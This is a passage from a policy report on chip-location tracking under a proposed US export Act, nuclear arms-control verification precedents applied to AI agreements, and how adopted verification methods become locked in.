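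Nvidia's use of tracking software has since weakened the claim that tracking is untested. On 30 November 2026, according to EconoTimes, the company began requiring emerging cloud providers outside the United States to run its software. The tool was already in wide use, so software tracking works on a large scale when customers cooperate, but it has not had a comparable test against customers who want to hide their chips.

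The company has also changed its position on whether AI chips are being smuggled. ChinaTechNews' *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, saying in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026, Huang told a Senate committee that smuggling was happening and blamed leaks along a vast supply chain. This reversal removes one argument against paying for tracking, though it doesn't show that tracking works. It also gives Congress a reason not to rely on the industry's assurances alone.

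Based on the evidence so far, Foster is probably right that Nvidia can build the feature. The association called the system untested in March, and its case has weakened since then. Its strongest remaining argument is about reliability. To settle that question, a pilot would have to include people trying to cheat.

### A feasibility test tied to one day

The dispute could have legal consequences, because the three drafts up to June limit Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". That date is the day the Act becomes law, even though the requirement comes months later. In the June version, Commerce would spend 210 days studying which techniques are feasible and then have to ask whether they had been feasible on the day the study began.

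Suppose the president signs the Act on 31 December 2026, and in March 2027 engineers demonstrate a much more secure ping. On a strict reading of the Act, Commerce could not require the better ping in its final rule in December 2027, because it was not feasible on the date of enactment. Commerce would have to wait for the assessment of enhancements, due by the end of 2028, and would then have up to two years to impose a requirement. If officials used all the time allowed, the better ping would become mandatory at the end of 2030, almost four years after the demonstration.

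These are maximum periods, so Commerce could move faster. But its specific power to require enhancements would seem to run out by the end of 2033, because the last scheduled assessment would be due by the end of 2031. The 2025 bill had a similar gap. It required Commerce to consider whether newly developed mechanisms should replace the secondary ones, but did not mention replacing the original location check.

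Without some limit of this kind, Commerce could set a deadline for a technique that did not yet exist, and companies might have to stop exporting while they tried to invent it. The clause also makes it harder for Commerce to postpone the first rule by arguing that something better is coming. On a more generous reading, the clause limits only what Commerce can demand, so companies could voluntarily use a newer method as long as Commerce found it convincing.

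The EU's duty to mark AI-generated content applies only as far as marking is technically feasible. This protects companies without fixing a date, because the clause refers to the state of the art, which advances as practice improves. Congress could achieve much the same by having the Commerce Department judge feasibility when it issues each rule. Chip companies' duty would then be less predictable, so they might reasonably ask for a transition period.

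The fixed date also gives companies that want an undemanding first rule a reason to withhold new techniques until after enactment. A technique demonstrated before then counts as evidence of feasibility, while one kept in the laboratory may not. Nvidia instead released Fleet Intelligence early, and its wide use before the Act passed would make it difficult to argue in court that software tracking had been infeasible on the date of enactment.

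CSET's plan for a testing period does not fit well with this clause. Tests after enactment could help Commerce choose between methods that already existed, but if a company substantially improved its method during the tests, the improvement might not count for the first rule. The tests would then be least useful for new techniques, even though these need testing most.

Even on the strict reading, the clause would not freeze the technology completely, because the June text does not limit Commerce's other enforcement authority over exports. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes how BIS had already made one type of export authorisation conditional on the applicant's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the intended country, and named delay-based checks as a possible way to do it. Commerce could probably add a newer method to such conditions without waiting for an assessment.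 But a later administration could remove those conditions just as easily, while a requirement in the Act would bind it.

### The rule against requiring new hardware

The June text also says that nothing in it directs Commerce to mandate a location mechanism that "requires physical changes to hardware". This narrows the options officials had been considering. In Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025), a senior official described discussions of both software and physical changes to chips.

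The clause provides only that the Act does not order Commerce to require new hardware. This is weaker than a ban, which would use the words "may not", so Commerce might still require new hardware under its general export powers. In practice, a company that opposed such a requirement would cite the clause as evidence of what Congress wanted, and cautious officials would probably stay with software. The text's description of pings also mentions only software and firmware.

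This preference may be sensible for the first few years, because a company can install software on chips that customers already own and replace it fairly cheaply if it proves flawed.

The drawback is weaker protection against people who physically possess the chip. If the chip stores its key where a skilled attacker can reach it, new software may be unable to fix the problem. Chip designers would then need to protect the key better in the hardware, but the Act would not directly require them to. The clause applies to the later enhancements too. Commerce could perhaps argue that the clause doesn't cover a tamper-resistant casing because the casing is not a "location verification mechanism", though a manufacturer could reply that the casing's only purpose is to make the location check reliable.

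The fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose might avoid this restriction. They use physical differences between chips instead of a stored key, so manufacturers may not need to change the chips at all. The requirement that a technique be feasible on the date of enactment would be harder to meet, because fingerprints that have worked only in small-scale tests are difficult to call feasible for every exported chip. Even if larger trials succeeded in 2027, Commerce might have to leave fingerprints out of its first rule and keep relying on stored keys, despite having a possible way to address key theft by then.

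## Oversight while the method is missing

If Congress passes the chip-tracking requirements, the Commerce Department will probably have to use imperfect location checks for several years. Governments have managed with imperfect checks for much longer in nuclear arms control, where each side had good reason to expect the other to cheat. They relied on interim measures, which are weaker checks used until a better method is ready.

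An overseer that lacks the verification method it needs can regulate something it can already check, combine several weak checks, or keep records for a later method to examine. Researchers propose all three for international agreements on AI, often with nuclear treaties as their model.

### Counting launchers instead of warheads

By the early 1970s a single long-range missile could carry several nuclear warheads, each aimed at a different target, so the number of warheads mattered more than the number of missiles. But once a missile was in its silo, outsiders could not count its warheads without inspecting it, as Lowenthal (1982) explains in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress. Moscow refused on-site inspections, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue*, but satellites could see the silos.

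The United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to limit launchers, meaning silos and the launch tubes on submarines. Their Interim Agreement of 1972, part of SALT I, held the United States to its existing 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union to its 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and similar means. The agreement set no limit on warheads, so both sides could keep adding them to the missiles they had.

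In SALT II, signed in 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union tried to account for what they cared about more directly, the number of warheads on each missile. They could watch each other's missile tests and count the warheads released, so the treaty presumed that certain types of missile carried as many warheads as they had ever released in a test.

This kind of rule is hard to cheat, but it penalises a country that loads fewer warheads than it could. Lowenthal worked out what a strict version would mean for President Reagan's 1982 proposal to limit each side to 5,000 missile warheads. The United States had 550 Minuteman III missiles, each carrying three warheads but tested with seven, and 320 Poseidons, each carrying nine or ten but tested with 14. Together these missiles carried fewer than 5,000 warheads, but a strict rule would have counted 8,330. A country in this position would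 have to scrap missiles, and would then have a reason to load the rest with as many warheads as possible.

Negotiators had to separate weapons tests from "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which Soviet engineers used for digging and for putting out oil-well fires. Nobody could verify an explosion's purpose, so the two sides agreed to use its location instead, as Ifft recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*. Any explosion inside a declared test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful and came under a separate treaty with its own inspections.

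For AI, the nearest equivalent of a launcher is computing power. Inspectors can find chips and large data centres more easily than they can measure how dangerous a model is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China to limit the size of AI training runs. A compute threshold, which is a legal limit on the amount of computation, would stand in for a direct limit on a model's capability.

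Using a compute threshold as a substitute has the same weakness as counting launchers. Just as a military could fit more warheads on a missile, a developer with better algorithms can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation. The threshold would still give other countries some warning of very large projects, but it would need regular revision.

### A test limit without its checks

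Negotiators sometimes agree on a limit before they agree on how to verify it. In July 1974 the American and Soviet leaders signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. It did not enter into force until 11 December 1990.

Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes that the two sides produced the treaty in only five weeks. Each country would estimate the size of the other's explosions from the seismic waves they produced. But the strength of the waves also depends on the rock and how much water it contains, so explosions of the same size can produce stronger waves at one site than at another. Each country therefore promised to tell the other the true size and location of some of its past tests. The other could then compare these figures with its own seismic recordings and correct its estimates.

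Neither side had to hand over the data until ratification, and ratification stalled for political reasons. In 1976 both governments announced that they would observe the limit anyway. Until 1990 they accepted the limit without the checks that both had considered essential.

American newspapers soon printed accusations that the Soviets were cheating. Scientists could not refute them, because the measurements were consistent with explosions both above and below the limit. For example, if a seismic estimate of 180 kilotons could be wrong by a third in either direction, the true figure might be anywhere from 120 to 240 kilotons.

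Part of the error arose because the rock at the Soviet test site was harder than in Nevada and absorbed less of the blast, so Soviet explosions looked larger to American seismologists. British seismologists corrected for this better, and years later the Americans accepted that the lower British estimates were more accurate. Ifft writes that it is still unclear whether the Soviets ever exceeded the limit.

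The negotiators also foresaw that an honest country might exceed the limit by accident, because weapon designers cannot predict the size of an explosion exactly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty* reproduces the two governments' understanding that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation. Either side could still ask for consultations. An agreement on AI training could include a similar tolerance, since a developer may not know exactly how much computation a project will need.

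In November 1987 the two countries began to negotiate better checks. The main new method used a cable in a hole drilled near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable as it travelled upwards, and the speed of the wave showed how large the explosion was. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and a month later Americans measured a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits these joint experiments with making ratification possible. The Soviet Union monitored two American tests under the treaty, but it stopped its own testing in 1991, before the Americans could monitor any Soviet tests.

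The 150-kiloton limit probably did some good during the years without proper checks. Between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons, including three of 1.5 megatons or more. Seismologists would hardly have mistaken an explosion that large for a legal one, even with poor data about the rock. A rough check can therefore support a limit if the worst violations are very large.

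The accusations might have done less damage if the two countries had exchanged their calibration data when they signed the treaty. States that agree on a compute threshold could exchange records of past training runs when they sign, so that inspectors could start improving their estimates before ratification.

### Combining weak checks

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It combines several methods rather than depending on any single one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists five: accounting for declared material, on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite images.

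The methods have different blind spots. Accounting can reveal that uranium is missing from a declared plant, but it can't reveal an undeclared plant. Satellite images might show the building, and dust samples might contain traces of material that shouldn't be there. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was checking its declared sites. The agency then began to look harder for undeclared activity.

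The benefit of combining checks is easy to calculate if they are independent, meaning that a violation that escapes one is no more likely than any other to escape the next. Three independent checks that each catch 40% of violations will together catch about 78%, because the chance of a violation escaping all three is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%.

The three checks catch fewer violations if one trick defeats them all. If a quarter of violators learn such a trick, the checks still catch 78% of the other violations, but only 59% of the total. In the worst case, every violation that escapes one check also escapes the other two, and the three checks together catch no more than a single check would.

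Combining checks also raises the number of false alarms. If each of the three checks wrongly flags 5% of honest operators, and these errors are independent, together they flag about 14%. An overseer can limit the harm by treating a single alarm as a reason to investigate rather than as proof.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to large AI projects, defined as those using thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that each declared project is what its owner claims and that nobody is running an undeclared one. Based on 18 expert interviews, the paper proposes six largely independent layers of verification.

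| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted intercept data passing between chips and look for discrepancies with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chip |
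| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work accounts for all the computing done | Probably needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inspectors look for inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie successfully |
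| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily confirm the findings |

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of each layer could verify compliance on its own. The layers that rely on people are closest to ready, because a whistleblower programme needs no new technology. An evader could probably get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the devices.

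The layers available now are probably less independent than the full set of six would be, which weakens the case for combining them today. Whistleblower programmes and interviews can both fail for the same reason, for instance if a government runs a secret project with a small, loyal team. Intelligence agencies may still intercept the team's messages or notice its electricity use, but they also rely partly on human sources.

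A few physical checks are available now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers periodic and surprise inspections of data centres deployable today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The strictest form would add hardware tests and constant monitoring for active deception, which is not yet feasible. IAPS describes a cheaper option, where an auditor directs staff around a data centre by video call to confirm that the restricted chips are there. This could cover a gap in ping-based checks, because a switched-off chip can't answer a ping but may still be visible on a rack. The operator could try to stage the video, but would then have to defeat two different checks.

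The nuclear model only partly transfers to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms-control monitoring relies on physical measurements, which trained experts can validate against objective standards. Inspectors can count chips and measure power in much the same way. But they have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system will cause harm, and even very good checks on computing would not show this.

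### Records for a method that does not exist yet

Some evidence has to be collected early because little of it will be available later. In 1982 the Reagan administration wanted a later stage of its proposed treaty to limit throw weight, the total payload a missile can carry. American analysts estimated throw weight from the radio signals that Soviet missiles sent during test flights. According to Lowenthal, the US Defense Secretary had testified in 1979 that a new missile needed 20 to 30 tests before it was reliable. After that, the owner tested it only occasionally. If the United States had waited for the later stage to collect data, it would have missed most of the useful flights. Lowenthal concluded that the two sides would have to resolve the data problem in the first stage.

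AI training raises a similar problem. A developer may train a model and then delete the intermediate results. If a reliable way to check training runs appears in 2030, inspectors could apply it to a model trained in 2027 only if someone kept the records.

Developers will not want to hand over their code and data, which are valuable secrets. A cryptographic commitment lets them keep both while proving later that they have not altered them:

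1. The developer runs its training log through a public mathematical function, which turns it into a short string of characters.
2. It gives the string to the overseer and keeps the log. Nobody can work out the log's contents from the string, and changing even one character of the log would produce a different string.
3. Years later, the developer produces the log. An inspector runs it through the same function and checks that the result matches the old string.

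A match proves only that the log has not changed since the developer deposited the string. The log could have been false from the start, so inspectors need an independent record to compare it with. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all data that enters and leaves a group of AI computers, without requiring both sides to trust the same processor.

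Comparing logs with a chip inventory is simpler. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips and runs for 100 days, so it has a capacity of a million chip-days. If its logs account for only 800,000, the owner has to explain the other 200,000. Some chips may have been idle or broken, but inspectors can use a large unexplained gap to decide where to look. The inventory has to date from the same period as the logs, because a later count would not show how many chips were there at the time.

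The owner might also refuse to produce the log or claim to have lost it. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors can presume that a party that refuses to cooperate is hiding something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. An agreement could also make refusal a violation, so that inspectors would at least not have to prove what a missing file contained.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes an agreement that would use such records immediately. The United States and China would have to declare in advance any AI training run above a certain amount of computation. Laboratories and cloud providers would keep tamper-evident logs, and a joint office would compare these with chip inventories and other evidence. If something did not match, the office could ask for access to a site. The agreement would reduce the chance of either country being taken by surprise, but it would not stop either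 from building more powerful models.

### Which AI agreements states could verify

Harack and colleagues assessed how well states could verify several kinds of agreement in 2025 and how much that could change after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable in 2025? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
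| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

States can already verify the agreements in the first three rows, because these resemble older agreements on nuclear energy and other sensitive technologies. The political limits concern misuse, since a country that gives away chips has to accept the risk that the recipient will use them against it.

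Checking compliance with rules on what data centres compute requires new infrastructure. Harack and colleagues would begin with cryptographic commitments covering all the data, code and models in a data centre. Security features already in some chips could produce these commitments, as could new devices installed in the network. Both countries would also build and guard a neutral data centre. The country under inspection would send its data there in encrypted form, and the neutral computers would check that it matched the earlier commitments. They would then run the other country's secret tests on the data, and only the results would leave the building.

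Network devices might take months, and new mechanisms inside chips might take several years. The five years in the table are for a whole system that works at scale. According to the report, many questions about the cost and difficulty of the network approach remain unanswered.

Harack and colleagues made the estimate more credible by choosing pessimistic assumptions. For example, they assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that militaries and spy agencies would use AI for secret work that a treaty might still need to cover. Baker and colleagues agree that states could eventually become confident in such checks, but say this depends on solving a list of research problems rather than on a number of years.

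### The state of US–China talks

In May 2026 the United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). By 21 September they had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threatened national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

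Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House did announce a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes how their public positions differed. Disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military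 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

An incident channel needs little verification to be useful, because a country that receives a warning can often investigate it independently. But the channel can't reveal an incident that the other country hides. The reported agreement on military decisions is much harder to check. It resembles the last row of the table, where Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years. An outsider would have to know whether an officer had considered a decision or just approved the computer's recommendation, and militaries are unlikely to let foreigners watch.

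Outside government, researchers are preparing for more ambitious agreements. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, discusses methods based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. It concludes that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing. According to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, leading figures from the major AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

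IAPS suggests using export controls as a trial. A regulator that learns to track chips for its own purposes gains experience that could later help with a treaty, and gets some immediate benefit even if no treaty follows. But export controls are one-sided, and China has no reason to trust an American tracking system designed to keep chips away from it. A treaty would therefore probably need equipment that both countries had examined.

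Experts also disagree about how much verification can achieve between rivals. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Daley agrees that rivals might accept limited monitoring, but only if both want to avoid surprises. If one country expects a lead in AI to give it lasting dominance, it has little reason to warn the other, however good the monitoring is. Better verification would help only if both governments already saw some advantage in restraint.

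### When interim measures stay

Critics of interim measures worry that such measures give false assurance and become permanent. SALT I is evidence for both worries. The Soviet Union could stay within its launcher limit while adding warheads and making them more accurate. An American negotiator recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that by the end of 1978 it was obvious the negotiators were "negotiating on the wrong things". People who read that the two countries had frozen their launchers might reasonably have thought the arms race was slowing down.

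The Interim Agreement was meant to be temporary. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* says it had a five-year term. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it also obliged both sides to keep negotiating, and its terms were not to prejudice the outcome. But when it expired in 1977, both governments continued to observe it. The United States never ratified SALT II. START, the treaty that limited warheads and let inspectors check missiles for them, entered into force in December 1994, more than 22 years after the Interim Agreement.

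The 1963 test ban has lasted even longer. It prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. Daley writes that the Soviet Union had offered three inspections a year while the United States asked for seven. The parties promised to seek an end to all tests, but the comprehensive treaty of 1996 has never entered into force.

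Defenders of interim measures can reply that without on-site inspections, the likely alternative to a launcher limit in 1972 was no limit at all. Critics can answer that a weak agreement reduces the pressure for a strong one, which is plausible but hard to test. The early work did help later negotiators. The US Secretary of State told the Senate in 1982 that the START talks would reuse some of the data the two sides had compiled for earlier agreements.

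Overseers can reduce false assurance by stating openly what a check can detect. Lowenthal notes that American experts avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied certainty. They rated the adequacy of verification on five levels of confidence, from "very low" to "high". Overseers of an AI agreement could publish similar ratings, perhaps with high confidence in the number of large data centres and low confidence in what those centres compute.

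It also helps to set limits no stricter than the available checks can verify. When each superpower had thousands of warheads, a few hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance. Lowenthal warned that deep cuts would make the same amount of cheating matter more. Likewise, a compute threshold could still work if inspectors overlooked small data centres, but only if the threshold were generous.

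Daley warns that improving the checks later could expose secrets. Access that reassures one country can reveal the other's secrets, and better AI analysis makes this worse because it can extract more from the same evidence. This is a particular risk for records that countries keep for future inspectors, since a training log that seems harmless in 2026 might reveal valuable methods to an analyst in 2030. Commitments help because the owner keeps the log and deposits only a short string, but must still reveal the log for inspectors to use it. A country will probably keep better records if the agreement specifies from the start where inspectors may examine them and what questions they may ask.

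## Why an adopted method is hard to replace

The 1972 limits on missile launchers outlasted their five-year term because the United States and the Soviet Union had not agreed on a replacement. A verification method can also stay in use after a better one becomes available, because by then companies have bought equipment for the old method, officials have learned to use it, and other laws may refer to it.

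### What holds a method in place

Equipment is the most obvious source of lock-in. A regulator that has paid for a network of servers or sensors cannot get the money back, so it compares the running cost of the old method with the full cost of a new one. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, describe a firm with old machinery making the same comparison, and they don't regard keeping the machinery as a mistake. If there was a mistake, it was installing so much equipment.

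Inspectors also develop skills that don't transfer easily to a new method. Someone who has spent five years checking serial numbers in server racks may know which labels smugglers tend to forge, but that is little help in interpreting signal delays. So for a while after a change, inspectors may catch less with the better method than they did with the old one.

A better method might save each customer a little money, but the officially approved supplier could lose its whole market, so it usually lobbies harder than its customers do. Dickinson similarly argues that the benefits of technology law in general often go to a few well-organised companies, while the costs are spread thinly over everyone else.

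Old records can also tie a regulator to an old method. Suppose a regulator has ten years of location reports that chips signed with their stored keys, and then switches to recognising chips by their physical fingerprints. Investigators can't follow a chip's history across the change unless someone measures its fingerprint while its key still works, because the old reports identify the chip by its key.

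Finally, using an approved method gives companies legal protection. A company in the EU that moves to a better method before the harmonised standard changes is no longer presumed to comply with the law, and has to prove by other means that it does. Its lawyers may therefore advise waiting even when its engineers want to switch.

### Arthur's model of increasing returns

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur showed how early adoption can decide which technology wins. In his model, each technology improves as more people adopt it, an effect economists call increasing returns.

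Suppose verification method A is worth 10 to a company, plus 1 for each company that adopted it earlier. Method B arrives later and is worth 14 on the same terms. The next company to choose compares an established A with a B that nobody uses yet:

| Companies already using A | Value of A to the next company | Value of B to the next company | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | B |
| 3 | 13 | 14 | B |
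| 4 | 14 | 14 | Either |
| 5 | 15 | 14 | A |
| 20 | 30 | 14 | A |

Once more than four companies have adopted A, each newcomer rationally picks A, which makes A even more attractive to the next. But if B had been available from the start and every company had chosen it, each would have been better off by 4.

The gap also becomes more expensive to close as more companies adopt A. When five companies use A, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next company to try B, but when 20 use it, the subsidy would have to exceed 16. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an early version of the model, likewise concludes that small subsidies do nothing for a technology that the market has already shut out, while a large enough subsidy can drive out the dominant one.

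In that version both technologies are available from the beginning, and chance determines which one wins. Half the users naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first everyone picks their favourite. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that even users who naturally prefer the other choose it. An observer who knows everyone's preferences still can't predict which technology will win, and the winner may not be the better one.

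A legal mandate, rather than chance, can supply the early adopters. Suppose a law orders six companies to use A before B exists. A seventh company, in a country without such a law, would get 16 from A and 14 from B, so it would choose A. A would keep spreading even if the legislature then repealed the law.

Governments, like customers, can entrench a technology by adopting it early. Cowan (1990) argues that light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power largely because the US Navy adopted them early for submarines and spent heavily on developing them. By the time other designs were ready for the civilian market, light water was entrenched. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other designs, but this is hard to prove because the other designs were never developed as much.

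### How often lock-in does harm

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that markets often get stuck with bad technology. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they accept that early choices have lasting effects, but argue that many of these effects are harmless and that some choices turn out badly only because of facts nobody could have known at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people could have reached a better outcome with the information they had.

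By that standard, the first companies in the example did nothing wrong, because B did not exist when they chose A. Later companies might also be right to choose A, even if they could decide jointly. Suppose there will eventually be 100 companies, and each gains 1 from every other company that uses the same method, whether it joined earlier or later. If all 100 use A, each gets 109. If the first five keep A and the other 95 choose B, each of the 95 gets 108. If all 100 use B, each gets 113, which is 400 more in total than if all use A. Switching everyone to B is therefore worthwhile only if converting the first five companies costs less than 400.

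Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that markets can escape lock-in. If someone owns B, they can offer it cheaply to early users and recover the money later. Buyers who expect B to win can choose it from the start, and a very large buyer may benefit from B even if nobody else uses it.

Evidence from Liebowitz and Margolis undermines some of the best-known examples of lock-in. In 1983 Arthur cited the QWERTY keyboard as a clear case, because typists reportedly worked much faster on a rival layout designed by August Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis found that Dvorak himself had supervised a US Navy study that favoured his layout, and that other studies showed little or no advantage. The Beta video format had a two-year head start on VHS, but buyers switched to VHS because its tapes could record longer.

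This objection is much weaker when a law names the method. Even if the owner of B gave it away, companies might not adopt it, because using B would not satisfy the law. A large company that knew B was better still could not switch alone. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that less is known about lock-in outside markets, and they are less confident that the law can avoid it, because nobody can profit from selling a better statute.

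Lawmakers aren't bound to copy the first version of a law, though. Liebowitz and Margolis cite research on US state laws for limited liability companies, which found that the first version of a provision did not necessarily become the standard one. A government can also order everyone to switch on the same day, which a market can hardly do. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right overnight in 1967, although Arthur uses which side of the road people drive on as an example of lock-in.

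### Utah's Digital Signature Act

Utah's legislature favoured one verification technology for 11 years without locking many people in. The state's Digital Signature Act, signed on 9 March 1995, was meant to let strangers make binding contracts over the internet. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) explains that a signer has a private key that she keeps secret and a public key that anyone can look up. She signs a document with the private key, and the recipient uses the public key to check the signature.

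The recipient also needs to know that the public key belongs to Alice. A company called a certification authority therefore checks her identity and issues a certificate linking her to the key. The authority signs the certificate with its own key. A higher authority, which in Utah was a state agency, vouches for that key.

The original Act endorsed a particular certificate standard, X.509. According to FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and “Digital Signature” Legislation*, it also gave licensed authorities favourable liability rules. A person needed "clear and convincing evidence" to dispute a digital signature, but could challenge a paper signature just by denying it. Anyone who carelessly lost control of a private key faced unlimited liability, and one commentator warned that a person could lose their house by choosing a poor password.

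Critics warned early on that digital signature laws could lock in business models that the market would otherwise reject. *Legislating Market Winners* (Biddle, 1997) urged states to abandon these laws and only remove specific legal barriers to electronic commerce. In reply, *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* (Melling) argued that a legislature could avoid picking winners by writing default rules that people could change by contract.

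For a while Utah's approach seemed likely to spread, and by April 1996 more than ten other states were developing digital signature laws. But Utah itself had no licensed authority until 19 November 1997, according to Jueneman's mailing-list post *Utah Licenses Digital Signature Trust* (1997). The licence went to a subsidiary of a local bank (American Banker, *Utah Licenses Zions Unit for Digital ID*). The subsidiary and a New York company, CertCo, built the state's system under a deal worth close to $50,000. CertCo hoped the work would help it win business in other states (Nextgov, *CertCo Leverages Utah Digital Signature Deal*, 1997).

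Customers showed little interest in these certificates. Winn (2001) found in *The Emperor's New Clothes* that almost no internet contracts, and possibly none, relied on them. Online shops used the credit-card system instead, and companies that traded regularly agreed on their own rules. The underlying cryptography did succeed in securing connections between web browsers and websites, where users didn't have to do anything to make it work. According to figures Winn cites, VeriSign, a leading supplier, had installed more than 25,000 certificates on financial institutions' servers since 1998 but only about 345 for their clients.

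In 2000 Utah adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, which does not favour any technology, and Congress took the same approach in a federal law. Utah's legislature also made it optional for the state agency to act as a certification authority, replacing "shall" with "may" (*Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000)). The governor signed the repeal of the 1995 Act on 10 March 2006, effective 1 May. The National Notary Association blames the 1995 Act's failure on its conflict with the newer, neutral laws and on the technology's lack of users in the state (*UT Senate Bill 20*).

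As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 20* repealed 29 sections of the Act and amended 12 sections of other laws, including rules for notaries and limited liability companies. But it appropriated no money, and few people had any equipment or habits to change.

Utah offered legal advantages for using certificates but did not require them. This partly supports Melling's view that optional rules do less to pick winners. Optional rules can still do harm. Winn thought that laws written for contracts between strangers might hinder companies building private systems with their own rules. If Utah had required a certificate for every electronic contract, many businesses would have bought one, and the legislature would probably have found repeal much harder.

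### Paperless voting machines

In the disputed presidential election of 2000, officials in Florida struggled to interpret partly punched cards. The US Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act, signed on 29 October 2002. Over the following years, Congress gave the states more than $3 billion, including about $300 million specifically to replace punch-card and lever machines.

The Act encouraged electronic voting without requiring it. From 2006, every polling place in a federal election had to have equipment that disabled voters could use privately and independently. The Act named electronic machines as one option but allowed other suitable systems. Many states and counties bought touchscreens that stored votes only in computer memory.

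These machines weakened an old verification method, the recount. With paper ballots, officials can check a computer's total by counting the ballots again. The Act required a paper record for audits, but a touchscreen machine could comply by printing votes from its memory after the polls closed. If the machine had recorded a vote wrongly, the printout would contain the same error.

In November 2006, touchscreen voting machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice for Congress on about 18,000 ballots. The official margin in that race was 369 votes. Poor screen design may explain many of the missing votes, but there were no paper ballots to show what those voters intended.

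The states took very different amounts of time to return to paper:

| State | Return to paper | What replacement took |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | 2008, for most voters | A 2007 law and about $28 million for new equipment |
| Maryland | 2016 | A 2007 law that aimed for 2010, followed by years without enough funding |
| Virginia | 2017 | An order withdrawing approval of the remaining paperless machines two months before an election |
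| Georgia | 2020 | A new state law, a court order against further use of the old machines, and a contract for about $107 million |

Replacing Georgia's touchscreens cost roughly twice the $54 million or so that the state paid for them in 2002, before adjusting for inflation. The new machines print a paper ballot that a scanner counts. Congress provided another $380 million for election security in 2018 and $425 million for 2020, and states could spend some of it on replacing paperless machines. Louisiana still used paperless machines in the 2024 presidential election, 22 years after the Act.

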